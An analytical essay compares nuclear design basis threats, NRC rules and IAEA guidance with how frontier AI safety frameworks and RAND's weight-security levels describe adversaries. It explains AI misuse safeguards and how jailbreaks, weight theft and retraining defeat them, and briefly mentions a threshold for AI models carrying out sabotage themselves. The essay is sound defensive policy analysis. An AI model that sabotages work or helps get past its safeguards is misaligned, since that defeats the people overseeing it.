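# Attributes of a nuclear design basis threat that frontier AI misuse actor profiles leave out

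## The nuclear design basis threat and its attributes

A design basis threat is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear site's protection must be able to defeat. It covers how many attackers there are, how well trained they are, what they carry, and whether someone on the staff helps them. Security planners call each of these features an attribute. The phrase comes from reactor engineering, where the design basis is the set of conditions a plant must withstand, such as an earthquake of a certain strength. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear sites in the United States, says its rules have included design basis threats since 1979. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes advice for countries that want to write their own.

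Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, now write something similar. In documents called safety frameworks, they describe the people they fear will use a model to get help with, for example, a biological weapon or a large cyber attack. These descriptions focus mostly on how much those people already know. A design basis threat covers many more attributes, so it is useful for checking what the AI descriptions leave out.

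### How a description becomes a defence

*U.S. Design Basis Threat Requirements* (Varnado, 2011), a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories, defines a design basis threat as "a profile of the type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary". Protection depends mostly on how regulators and operators use the profile.

In the IAEA's voluntary 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, the process starts with a national threat assessment. Police, intelligence agencies and the regulator pool what they know about everyone who might attack a nuclear site. The authorities use this assessment to draw up the design basis threat, which they give to the operators, the companies that run the sites. Each operator then works with the regulator to turn the threat description into attack scenarios for its own plant,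 specifying the attackers, their tools, their route and their target. The operator designs barriers, alarms and guard posts to stop the attacks in these scenarios and writes the design into a security plan. The site can operate once the regulator has reviewed and approved the plan.

The description of the adversary stays the same from plant to plant, but the scenarios differ. A site on a river and a site in a desert can face the same adversary and still need quite different defences.

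A government can regulate more simply by keeping its threat information to itself and telling operators what to install. The IAEA calls the document behind such orders a representative threat statement and says it can be used where an attack would do less harm. It advises states to consider a full design basis threat for the worst cases, which are theft of the most dangerous nuclear material and sabotage that could release a lot of radiation. A design basis threat takes more money and skill from both regulator and operator, but it lets each site spend on the attacks it has to stop.

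American regulators also test the result with mock attacks called force-on-force exercises. A team with the capabilities described in the design basis threat tries to get in and "destroy" a target set, a group of equipment whose combined loss would damage the nuclear fuel. Congress requires these exercises at least once every three years, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, a 2014 Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators. The NRC held 23 force-on-force inspections in 2012, and in one exercise the attackers "destroyed" a complete target set.

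A rule change that the NRC proposed in June 2026 shows how much can depend on the description of the adversary. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), plants would no longer need a minimum of ten armed responders, they would run two tactical drills a year instead of four, and the standard of "high assurance" would become "reasonable assurance" (the Commission decided in 2016 that the two are equivalent). Plants would still have to protect against the design basis threat, and for some new reactors the description would matter more than before. If the owner could show that the described adversary could not cause a large release of radiation, even if no guard or operator intervened, the plant could skip the rest of the main physical protection section, including armed response. Cyber security and staff vetting rules would remain where they apply. If the description left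 out an attribute, a plant with this exemption could easily have nobody on site equipped to handle it.

### The American rule, clause by clause

The public text is section 73.1 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). It contains two design basis threats, one for radiological sabotage (damaging a plant so as to expose the public to radiation) and one for theft of large amounts of weapons-usable material. Their lists of attributes match almost word for word.

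Each list opens with modes of attack. The attackers may use open violence, stealth or deception, including diversions, and the site must be ready for four arrangements: one group at one entry point, several groups at several entry points, groups combined with lone individuals, and individuals each using a different entry point. Older versions of the rule used the phrases "several persons" and "small group". In *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice explaining the last major revision, the NRC called those phrases too subjective and dropped them. It argued that this made the adversary more flexible, because a mock attack team can study the defences and then decide whether to concentrate its people or split them up.

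The design basis threat assumes attackers who are well trained, with military skills, and dedicated, "willing to kill or be killed", and who know enough to identify the equipment or rooms that matter. The quoted phrase dates from 2007, when the NRC wrote that it had assumed this level of commitment since its first design basis threats. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a persistent critic of the agency, disputed that history in Nuclear Engineering International in early 2010, writing that the conventional wisdom in the 1970s was that terrorists would not die for their cause. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right because so much of the detail is secret.

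The attackers also have inside help. The rule allows for passive insiders (who provide information), active insiders (who open doors, disable alarms or join the fighting), or both. In 2007 the NRC removed the word "individual" so that the text no longer implies a single helper. A separate clause adds "an internal threat", which Varnado interprets as an insider acting without an outside attack. The NRC defines "insider" fairly narrowly. An adversary who had infiltrated a police or rescue force that comes to the plant in an emergency would count as an external attacker using deception, because such forces are outside the licensee's workforce and have no unescorted access to the protected area.

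The attackers have "suitable" weapons, including hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and good accuracy at long range. Before 2007 the text read "up to and including", which set a ceiling. It now reads "including", so the automatic weapons are only an example of what the attackers might bring. They can also bring any equipment they can carry by hand, including explosives and incapacitating agents, so guards must have gas masks. Land and water vehicles can bring the attackers and their gear close to the target. An earlier text limited the land vehicles to four-wheel drive. The attackers can also use a land or water vehicle as a bomb, and may time it to go with an assault. Some classes of licensee are exempt from the vehicle clauses, so the adversary differs slightly between licensees even within one country.

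The last item is "a cyber attack", and it does not specify the attacker's skill, tools or purpose. The NRC added it in 2007, partly because a member of the public had asked for a proper assessment of computer threats.

The NRC considered long-lasting fires, as Congress had told it to, but left them off its list of attributes, reasoning that a fire is a result of an attack rather than a characteristic of the attacker. It also left out attacks from the air, which it considers the responsibility of the military and aviation security. NRC staff look at tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, and the agency does not claim to cover every imaginable attack.

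### What stays secret

The public regulation legally binds operators but leaves out much of the detail about the adversary. That detail is in adversary characteristics documents, which contain classified or otherwise protected information and go only to cleared people who need them. The documents cover, for example, particular weapons and ammunition. The size of the vehicle bomb and, most importantly, the number of attackers are also secret. The NRC can update these documents without changing the regulation, provided the new details fit its wording, and loose words such as "including" leave room for additions.

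The NRC has at least described how it arrived at the number of attackers. Analysts looked at group size in hundreds of terrorist attacks over several years and kept the rare very large ones in the sample. They also studied known attacks on protected facilities and terrorist training manuals. Some members of the public wanted the figure to match the nineteen hijackers of 11 September 2001. The agency replied that official bodies disagree on how to count that day's attacks. The government's annual terrorism report had described four separate but coordinated hijackings, which works out to fewer than five people per attack on average, while the FBI had recorded a single act by four teams.

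Lyman, a critic, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that the design basis threat of the 1990s was well known to consist of one team of three attackers, helped by one passive insider who could describe the plant but took no part in the assault. Citing an internal NRC memorandum, Lyman reported that nearly half of the plant sites failed to protect a target set from this force in exercises, although managers had months of notice before each one. For the number adopted after 2001, Lyman relied on *Time* magazine, which reported in 2005 that it was "less than double the old figure", or at most five attackers if the old figure was three.

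Results later improved. Lyman counted two failures in 24 inspections in 2008, against an adversary that everyone agrees was stronger. But a pass only means that the guards beat the attackers described in the document, and the grading at the time did not record whether they won comfortably or barely. A site can do well on every test and still be vulnerable if real attackers have an attribute that the description leaves out. The same is true of any safeguard tested against a written description of an adversary.

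### The IAEA's twenty attributes

The American rule shows what one regulator chose to include. The IAEA's guide is a more useful checklist because it covers the stage before anyone has decided what to leave out. Paragraph 2.16 describes a potential adversary by motivation, intent and capabilities. Motivation is why someone would attack: money, politics, ideology, a grudge against an employer, or coercion by somebody else. Intent is what they want to achieve, such as obtaining nuclear material, sabotaging a plant or embarrassing its operator. Capabilities include the number of people and their organisation, skills, equipment and access.

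Paragraph 5.19 then lists twenty attributes that a national threat assessment should consider at a minimum, though the IAEA accepts that data will sometimes be missing. The table below groups these attributes, in categories that are not the IAEA's, and compares them with two finished design basis threats, the model in the guide's appendix and the one in the American rule.

| Group | Assessment list (paragraph 5.19) | Model table (appendix) | American rule (10 CFR 73.1) |
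|---|---|---|---|
| Aims and commitment | Motivations; intentions; dedication; persistence | Theft; sabotage; willingness to kill; willingness to die; persistence (cyber only) | Separate threats for sabotage and theft; dedicated, willing to kill or be killed |
| People | Number in the group; support structures | Number | Modes of attack (the number is secret) |
| Means | Weapons; explosives; tools; transport; funding | Weapons; explosives; tools; pathway; funding; software tools; hardware tools | Weapons; hand-carried equipment; vehicles; vehicle bombs |
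| Skill and knowledge | Practical skills; computer skills; knowledge of targets; demonstrated capabilities | Technical skills; cyber expertise | Military training; knowledge of key equipment and locations |
| Access | Likely modes of access; influence over operations or staff; exploitation of insiders | Insider support; contributing insider (physical); contributing insider (cyber); influence over the supply chain | Active or passive inside help; internal threat |
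| Method | Tactics; planning skills | Tactics; planning skills | Assault, stealth or deception; cyber attack |

Several of these entries are broader than their names suggest. The number of adversaries includes the people who coordinate and support the attack and those who carry it out. Funding covers where the money comes from and how the group gets access to it. For insiders, the assessors should ask how many there might be, whether they would turn violent, and whether they help willingly or because someone has coerced or tricked them. Tactics include reconnaissance and social engineering (talking people into giving away access). Knowledge of targets ranges from floor plans to how a site buys spare parts.

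Skill and knowledge, the features AI frameworks mostly rely on, make up four or five of the twenty attributes, depending on whether planning is included.

The model table is a blank form with 21 rows and two columns, one for an armed adversary and one for an unarmed one. Each cell contains an instruction for filling it in. Theft and sabotage are each marked yes or no, with optional detail on how much material is stolen and whether it is taken all at once or over a long period. The "number" row takes a figure, and funding is rated low or high. Examples of planning skills are staging a diversion, attacking simultaneously in smaller groups, and mounting a "blended" attack that combines a computer intrusion with a physical one. Eight rows cover physical matters and six cover cyber ones. Each of these blocks has a row for the insider's job, such as security guard or material handler in the physical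 block and system administrator or outside vendor in the cyber block.

Some of the twenty listed attributes, such as outside support structures, have no row of their own in this form, and others are reduced to a choice between two words. The IAEA offers the form only as an example, so a state can add whatever it thinks is missing.

### Two rules for assembling an adversary

The IAEA warns in paragraph 6.16 against taking the worst value for every row, because the attributes must form a combination "that could realistically occur together in an adversary". Suppose an assessment has identified a well-funded criminal gang of thirty, none of whom would risk their lives, and a lone extremist who owns a rifle and is ready to die. Picking the extreme of each attribute produces thirty well-funded, suicidal attackers. A site that prepares for such a group will spend a lot of money on a threat that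 nobody has seen any sign of.

The guide's remedy is to sort adversaries into types and give each type a range of attributes that belong together. The types may have labels such as "terrorists" or "criminals" for convenience, but each type is defined by its attributes. The NRC uses slightly different language, calling its own description a "composite" set of features that private guards should reasonably have to defend against. A composite can still be realistic, but whether this one is depends on details in the secret documents.

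The rule means that when an attribute is added to a description, its value has to fit the others. For example, an adversary with a great deal of money can probably hire skilled people, and one with many members is more likely to leak information. Changing one value may therefore require changing some of the others.

Under paragraph 6.11, officials must ignore existing defences when they decide which adversaries are capable of a serious attack, and only afterwards consider what would stop them. Otherwise, an analyst might leave a gang out of the design basis threat because it could not get through a plant's fence. Years later, the operator might remove the fence to save money, having found that it was not needed against any adversary in the design basis threat, and the gang could then get in. The IAEA explains this danger in a footnote and calls the rule deliberately conservative.

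Officials screen adversaries for capability before motive. They identify the targets where an attack would have unacceptable consequences, keep the adversaries capable of causing those consequences, and then assess whether each has enough motivation or intent. They may drop an adversary who has neither. The IAEA urges caution here, particularly when a highly capable adversary merely seems uninterested, and it wants officials to record in writing the reason for each exclusion so that they can revisit it when new information arrives. It also wants assessors to consider credible capabilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated.

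### Where time and motivation come in

Neither the American rule nor the IAEA's model table has an entry for the attackers' motivation or the time available to them. Short summaries tend to say that a design basis threat fixes both, which isn't quite right.

Time enters the process in two other places. One is persistence, the adversary's ability to keep trying over a long period or to attack repeatedly. It is the second of the twenty attributes in paragraph 5.19, and the IAEA separately tells assessors to consider adversaries who plan attacks in several stages over extended periods. In the model table, persistence appears only in the cyber block, not the physical one, and the choices are "long term and/or repeated attacking capability". The other is the attack scenario, where minutes and seconds matter. Under paragraph 7.11, the operator estimates how long each barrier would delay these particular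 attackers and how likely the sensors are to detect them.

This division makes sense because the time available depends on the site as much as on the attacker. The same three people with the same tools might need two minutes at one plant and twenty at another, and how long they have depends on when an alarm goes off and how far away the guards are. A regulator writing one description for every plant therefore can't specify the time available, only the things it depends on.

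Officials use motivation mainly during screening, when they decide which adversaries belong on the list. The finished description omits most of it because guards need to know whether attackers will shoot and whether they will retreat under fire, and it makes little difference to them whether the cause is religion or money. The description keeps the parts of motive that affect how attackers fight. The American text includes "dedicated" and "willing to kill or be killed", and the model table has two yes-or-no rows on killing and dying. The description also includes intent, as the choice between theft and sabotage.

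### What protects an AI model from misuse

An attacker at a nuclear plant usually starts outside the fence, while someone who wants to misuse an AI model can often start as a customer. Most frontier models run on computers their developer owns or rents, and users reach them through an app or an API. Each request therefore passes through systems the developer controls, and the developer can put safeguards at several points in them.

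The first safeguard is in the model itself, which developers train to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a biological weapon. Refusals take few resources to run and apply in every conversation, but they depend on the model recognising what it is being asked for. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block.

Developers often add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that check the user's input, the main model's output, or both, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Because the classifier is separate, a trick that works on the main model may still fail. Stricter settings let fewer bad requests through, but they also block legitimate biologists and security researchers.

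Refusals and classifiers mostly work on one conversation at a time. Developers also monitor usage for patterns across many conversations or accounts, often after the event, using automated tools and sometimes human reviewers. This can catch someone who spreads a project over weeks of harmless-looking questions. When developers find misuse, they can ban the account, though the person behind it may be able to open another.

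Access checks work earlier, by controlling who can use what. A developer may ask for proof of identity, or may reserve a model's most sensitive abilities for organisations it has vetted. The developer can then relax the filters for people with a good reason to ask. These checks also create a group of trusted users whose accounts are worth stealing or borrowing.

A model's misuse safeguards are refusals, classifiers, monitoring, bans and access checks. Security of the weights is a separate matter. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. A thief with the weights and enough computing power can run the model privately, without classifiers or the risk of an account ban, and can retrain it not to refuse. Developers guard against weight theft with ordinary security measures: limiting which employees can reach the files,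 encrypting them, and watching for large transfers of data out of the company. Theft is not a concern for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and modify its weights. Its developer can still train it to refuse before release, but has no dependable way to keep users from undoing that training.

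## The actors that frontier AI frameworks name

AI safety frameworks involve two kinds of actor, the threshold actor and the design adversary. A threshold is the point at which a model gives so much dangerous help that its developer has to strengthen the safeguards. Developers usually define that point partly by who receives the help, and this person or group is the threshold actor. The design adversary is the person or group the safeguards have to stop, and it is the only kind of actor in a nuclear design basis threat. The two can be quite different. For example, a developer may decide that a model has become dangerous once it can help a biology student, while the group working hardest to get past the classifiers has funding and several members with doctorates.

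Developers revise these documents often, so the version matters. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on a web page updated on 2 December. OpenAI has two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). But the company was still using the framework's thresholds in November, according to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

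Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. Many other developers have similar frameworks. METR, a research group that tests AI models, compares those of twelve developers, including Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### OpenAI's novices, experts and small organisations

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI sorts a model's help with biological and chemical weapons into three tiers. At tier 1, the model offers little more than a search engine would, or gives experts some minor help. At tier 2, it gives meaningful help to "novice" actors and enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and it measures the help against the tools available in 2021. At tier 3, either an expert can use the model to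 develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model, connected to laboratory equipment, can complete the whole engineering process without human involvement.

The tiers specify only how much each of these actors knows. A novice could work alone or with twenty others, in a kitchen or a rented laboratory, for a weekend or five years. Anyone testing whether a model has reached tier 2 has to fill in those details first, and two careful testers could fill them in differently and reach different conclusions about the same model.

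OpenAI says it builds its safeguards principally against biological and chemical threats. For nuclear weapons, it points to physical barriers such as the need for fissile material and specialised equipment, and adds that much of the necessary knowledge is classified. Tools and materials therefore help to explain this focus, but OpenAI's descriptions of the novice and the expert don't mention them.

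At cyber tier 2, the model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" ("uplift" means the extra ability somebody gains from a model). It does so by removing bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at a larger scale, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The phrase "small organizations" suggests several people who pool their money and divide up the work, but OpenAI gives no skill level, headcount or budget, so it could cover a ransomware crew of four or a firm of fifty. OpenAI seems to have added the phrase deliberately, because the corresponding threshold in the Preparedness Framework uses almost the same words about bottlenecks and automation without mentioning any human actor.

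This tier also includes tactics and time, but as model capabilities. OpenAI's examples include "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive" campaigns and avoiding discovery. A nuclear regulator would list these as attributes of the attackers. Treating them as model capabilities makes sense for judging how dangerous the model is, but it gives no guidance on how patient or stealthy the design adversary, a user trying to get past the safeguards, will be.

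At cyber tier 3, the human has almost no role. The model either finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out a new kind of attack given only a high-level goal. This tier corresponds to the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI's models have now reached. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out critical capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that Astra met the threshold because it could attack many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The system card that Mowshowitz quotes puts both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at this level, and OpenAI released both in November.

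If a model needs no human guidance, the user's expertise hardly matters. Dangerous users then differ from harmless ones in other attributes of a design basis threat that OpenAI's top cyber tier does not specify, such as what they want, which systems they can already access and how long they will keep trying.

### Anthropic's graduates and its funded team

Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a three-column table. The first column describes a capability, the second gives the company's own plan for dealing with it, and the third gives recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. How firmly Anthropic has promised to stop a given adversary therefore depends on the column in which that adversary appears.

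A model crosses the first threshold if it can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This description is slightly broader than OpenAI's novice, who must have a *relevant* background. A mathematics graduate with no laboratory experience fits Anthropic's description but arguably not OpenAI's.

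The third column of the same row describes actors by group size instead of education. It recommends that developers be able to show convincingly that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make "individual users and relatively small teams" much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The phrase covers teams with any level of knowledge, including three experienced virologists or three mathematics graduates. Those two teams would probably ask a model very different questions, and the virologists would be better at disguising theirs. The recommendation also calls for safeguards that are hard to "reliably, sustainably" get around by jailbreaking. "Sustainably" is about as close as Anthropic comes here to specifying a time period. It implies that the attacker needs help for longer than an afternoon, without indicating whether that means weeks or years.

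Anthropic's second threshold, for new kinds of weapon, is the clearest case of an AI framework describing people by more than their knowledge. It covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and the actor is a "well-resourced team". A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading international universities. A model crosses the threshold if this team could use it to design and deploy a new agent from start to finish, but would have needed to recruit a world-leading specialist in a world with no AI models better than those of 2023. Anthropic suggests there are only hundreds of such specialists.

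The model's contribution is still expertise, since it takes the place of the missing specialist. But asking whether it can do so only makes sense if the team has nearly everything else it needs, so Anthropic had to specify the team's other resources. A team with no money could not produce a weapon even if the model replaced the specialist perfectly. Anthropic also writes that it is focusing on teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. Similarly, the IAEA tells officials to choose attributes of nuclear adversaries that could occur together. A team with millions of dollars and a few recent doctorates is more plausible than one with millions of dollars and nobody who has finished a degree.

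The profile still omits the team's size, its deadline, and whether it has an insider at the AI company. "Millions of dollars" could mean two million or ninety million. The wording is also quite recent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report.

For a model past this threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry have safeguards strong enough that even "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. This recommendation specifies an adversary to design against, but it is separate from Anthropic's own plan. That plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers on detecting them early. The present protections include classifiers, access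 checks for trusted users and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. These may stop a funded team, but Anthropic doesn't commit to that in its plan.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy is less firm. In it, Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

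Anthropic's last threshold concerns models that could automate research in fields where rapid progress might upset the balance of power, and for now it tests only for AI research itself. One way to cross it is for a model to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. There is no threshold actor, because the test compares the model with the company's own staff. There are several design adversaries, though. Developers should be able to argue that no user or team of users becomes significantly more dangerous, "including those backed by top-tier states", and the recommendations extend to malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive. (A further threshold deals with AI systems that might carry out sabotage themselves, so the adversary there is the model.)

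State backing also appears in a goal that Anthropic set in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company wanted an internal way of finding jailbreaks that would match or beat the combined efforts of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks they find. Anthropic wrote that success could help it keep its lead over state-backed attackers with "large teams devoted to bypassing our safeguards". It built an automated system, compared it with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September, and declared the goal met on 6 October.

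This is the nearest thing in these documents to a nuclear mock attack, because a known number of people set a standard for the attacking side. That standard may not closely match the adversary Anthropic has in mind. Bounty hunters generally work separately and for a reward, while a state team could share every partial success and work for years on salary. Outdoing the bounty hunters shows that Anthropic has a stronger test than before, but not how well the classifiers would hold up against a state team.

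### Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind has moved from describing actors by their expertise to describing them by their resources. Its first framework, in May 2024, had separate biological thresholds for help to non-experts and help to experts. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns actors with low to medium resources. The framework doesn't tie "resources" to a sum of money or a list of equipment, and the term could easily include skilled staff. The old thresholds distinguished a wealthy amateur from a penniless expert, but it isn't obvious whether the new one covers either of them.

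Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework keeps the critical capability levels and adds tracked capability levels. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) places the tracked levels below the company's red lines. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the addition but criticises Google for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability. In October, Google assessed a new model against both kinds of level in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

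Meta and Amazon both described people by skill in the frameworks they published in 2025. Meta's biological and chemical outcomes paired low- and moderate-skill actors with known weapons of medium impact, and high-skill actors with the most serious weapons. For cyber attacks, Meta listed outcomes such as breaking into a well-protected corporate network but named no attacker. Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is help that would let someone without subject-matter expertise reliably produce and deploy one. Its cyber threshold concerns a moderately skilled actor, such as an individual with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations.

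Microsoft's 2025 framework has a looser headline definition, covering any actor trying to develop and deploy such a weapon. xAI used a measure that doesn't require defining an actor, aiming for its model to answer no more than one in twenty restricted questions. That rate is easy to check, but it counts every questioner equally. An attacker who can ask a thousand times may care little that the model refuses nineteen requests out of twenty.

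### The profiles side by side

The table below compares the actors in these frameworks with six attributes from the nuclear list and adds a column for expertise. It covers people who misuse a model through the product and, in Anthropic's last row, people who misuse it from inside the company. "Fixed" means that the developer gives a value, even a rough one, that is definite enough to build a test around. "Hinted" means that the wording narrows the possible values but doesn't specify one. An entry is also "absent" if the framework gives a tactic or length of time for the model and not for the person, as in OpenAI's cyber tiers. The table omits Microsoft's headline definition and xAI's answer rate because they describe too little about a person.

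| Framework and threshold | Expertise | Number | Tools and money | Inside help | Tactics | Motivation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, tiers 2 and 3 | Fixed | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Hinted | Absent |
| OpenAI, cyber, tier 2 | Absent | Hinted | Hinted | Absent | Absent | Hinted | Absent |
| OpenAI, cyber, tier 3 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Hinted | Absent |
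| Anthropic, known weapons | Fixed | Hinted | Absent | Absent | Hinted | Absent | Hinted |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Fixed | Hinted | Fixed | Absent | Hinted | Absent | Hinted |
| Anthropic, automated research | Absent | Hinted | Hinted | Fixed | Hinted | Hinted | Hinted |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, weapons of mass destruction | Absent | Absent | Hinted | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Meta 2025, biological and chemical | Hinted | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
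| Amazon 2025, cyber | Fixed | Hinted | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks are judgement calls. OpenAI is marked "hinted" for motivation because its risk category definitions refer to "malicious actors", which excludes careless people but little else. Anthropic is marked "hinted" for tactics because it names jailbreaking and modifying models. The mark for inside help in the automated research row is "fixed" because Anthropic specifies the highest level of access anyone in the company has, though not how many insiders there are or whether they work together.

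Expertise is the only attribute specified in more than one row. The usual claim that AI frameworks describe people mainly by what they know is about right for biological and chemical weapons, but less accurate for cyber attacks. There, Amazon gives a skill level, but OpenAI's second tier describes an organisation and its third hardly involves a human. Google's version 3.0 doesn't fit the claim at all.

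In the exceptions, developers seem to add money, people or state support as the feared capability gets more advanced. Anthropic specifies no budget for its science graduates, but its novel weapons team has millions of dollars, and users at the last threshold may have a major state's backing. Perhaps this is because a developer can imagine a beginner without much context, but can't easily imagine a serious weapons programme without asking who pays for it. OpenAI's biological tiers are a counterexample, because OpenAI gives its tier 3 expert no more resources than its tier 2 novice.

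No row specifies number, tactics, motivation or time. The missing number is the most surprising omission because it would be the easiest to supply. Anthropic refers to individuals, groups, small teams and large teams, and someone at the company presumably has rough figures in mind for each.

The best defence of the frameworks is that the missing attributes may exist in unpublished documents. OpenAI says it develops risk scenarios and threat models, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on threat modelling for weapons of mass destruction. The NRC keeps the number of attackers secret, and a developer has similar reasons not to publish exactly how determined an attacker its classifiers can withstand. "Absent" in the table therefore means only that the attribute is missing from the published framework.

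The comparison with the NRC is imperfect because the NRC's public rule names most of the attributes that its secret documents describe in detail. With most AI frameworks, an outsider can't tell whether an attribute is secret or nobody has considered it.

### How the same companies describe a weight thief

Developers describe adversaries' staff and budgets when they discuss theft of model weights, but not when they discuss misuse. Much of this detail comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation that does a lot of work for the government. The report divides attackers into five "operational capacity" categories. Each category covers operations roughly as capable as those of a reference team, or less capable, and the report describes that team in some detail.

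| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
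| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access (an insider, of course, has some) |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
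| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Three of the columns are attributes that the misuse profiles mostly lack. Every row here gives a value for number and time, which the earlier table leaves out entirely. The values also rise together, as the IAEA recommends, so no category combines a team of a thousand with a budget of $1,000. Expertise rises too, but it is one attribute among several. The budget per person is $100,000 in both categories 3 and 4, because staff and budget both grow tenfold between them. It rises to $1 million in category 5, where the team has years to spend it.

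Motive is the attribute that Nevo and colleagues mostly leave out, but it enters indirectly, because the main difference between a "standard" and a "top-priority" operation is how much the attacking institution wants the weights. An intelligence agency could move from category 4 to category 5 without hiring anyone if its government made stealing the weights a higher priority. The RAND team treats tactics separately, listing 38 ways of attacking the weights, from using stolen passwords to bribing staff, and estimating how feasible each one is for each category of attacker.

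The same work defines five matching security levels. A company at security level 4 (SL4) can probably stop most category 4 operations. Anthropic uses this scale in its current policy, recommending security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help a well-resourced team develop a new biological or chemical weapon. That row of Anthropic's table therefore covers two differently defined adversaries. The team that misuses the model through the product has millions of dollars and some recent doctorates, while the team that steals it, if SL4 is read through RAND's categories, has about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible set of industry rules, so the figure of a hundred people is a guide rather than a fixed requirement.

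An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) listed the types of thief that its main security standard had to stop, including activist hackers, organised criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company specifically and a few other groups with state-level backing. A design basis threat likewise states which adversaries the defences must stop and which they need not. Anthropic did not make a comparable distinction among people trying to jailbreak its models.

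Other developers describe thieves in a similar way. Google aligned its framework's security levels with RAND's, so its level 2 corresponds to stopping one capable person with several weeks and up to $10,000. The "Security Level 2+" in version 3.1 is higher, although RAND has no level with that name. xAI's 2025 framework has no profile of a misuser, but it does set a goal of preventing theft by a motivated non-state actor. That short description includes a motive of sorts and a limit on resources.

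The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to define a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors their security measures are meant to protect against. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other actors the developer expects, and the developer must take account of its models' current and likely future capabilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

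OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is its public summary of the document that the code requires. The security chapter describes layers of protection against network, device and personnel risks, including encryption and a rule that several people must approve access to the weights. The tiers for biological and cyber misuse have no term equivalent to "personnel".

A developer still could not copy RAND's figures into its misuse thresholds. An attacker targeting a company's network can use a hundred people and $10 million to obtain unknown software flaws or an employee's cooperation. Those resources would be used differently against a classifier, and RAND's table doesn't show how long a team of ten would need to find a reliable jailbreak. A misuse profile would need its own figures, based on evidence about how people attack safeguards.

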